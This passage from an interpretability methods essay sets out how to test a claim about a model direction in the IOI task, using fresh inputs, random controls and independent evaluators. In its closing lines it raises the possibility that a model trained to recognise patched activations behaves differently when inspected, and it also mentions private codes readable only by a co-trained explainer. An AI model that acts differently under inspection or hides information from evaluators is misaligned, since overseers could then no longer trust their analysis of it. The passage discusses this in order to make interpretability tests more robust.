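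The *new inputs* should use names, verbs and sentence patterns the researcher did not use in the search, and should mix both orders of the names. Sutter and colleagues' learned maps failed on unfamiliar names. Mixing the orders also rules out circuits that copy whichever name is in a fixed position, which may be how some of the alternative IOI circuits worked. The MLP direction would have passed this part, so new inputs can't replace the random control.

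Finally, an *independent evaluator*, who took no part in the search, receives the claim in words and predicts what each patch will do. Other evaluators receive one of the rival descriptions or a description of an unrelated direction. If the claim doesn't lead to better predictions than its rivals, its wording adds nothing. This test would catch vague labels, as well as private codes that only the model trained alongside the explainer can read. The evaluator should also use a measure that the search did not optimise, such as which heads write different values along the direction. Makelov and colleagues checked this for their residual-stream direction and found that only the heads already known to write the signal wrote different values along it.

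A claim could pass all of this and still be incomplete. The model may carry the same information along a second route, as in the example with A and B, which a search for one direction would not reveal. So the researcher could say that the model uses this direction on sentences like the ones tested, but not that it uses only this direction. The test also assumes that the model behaves normally when patched. A model trained to recognise patched activations could in principle treat them differently, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper did with fragments of text.
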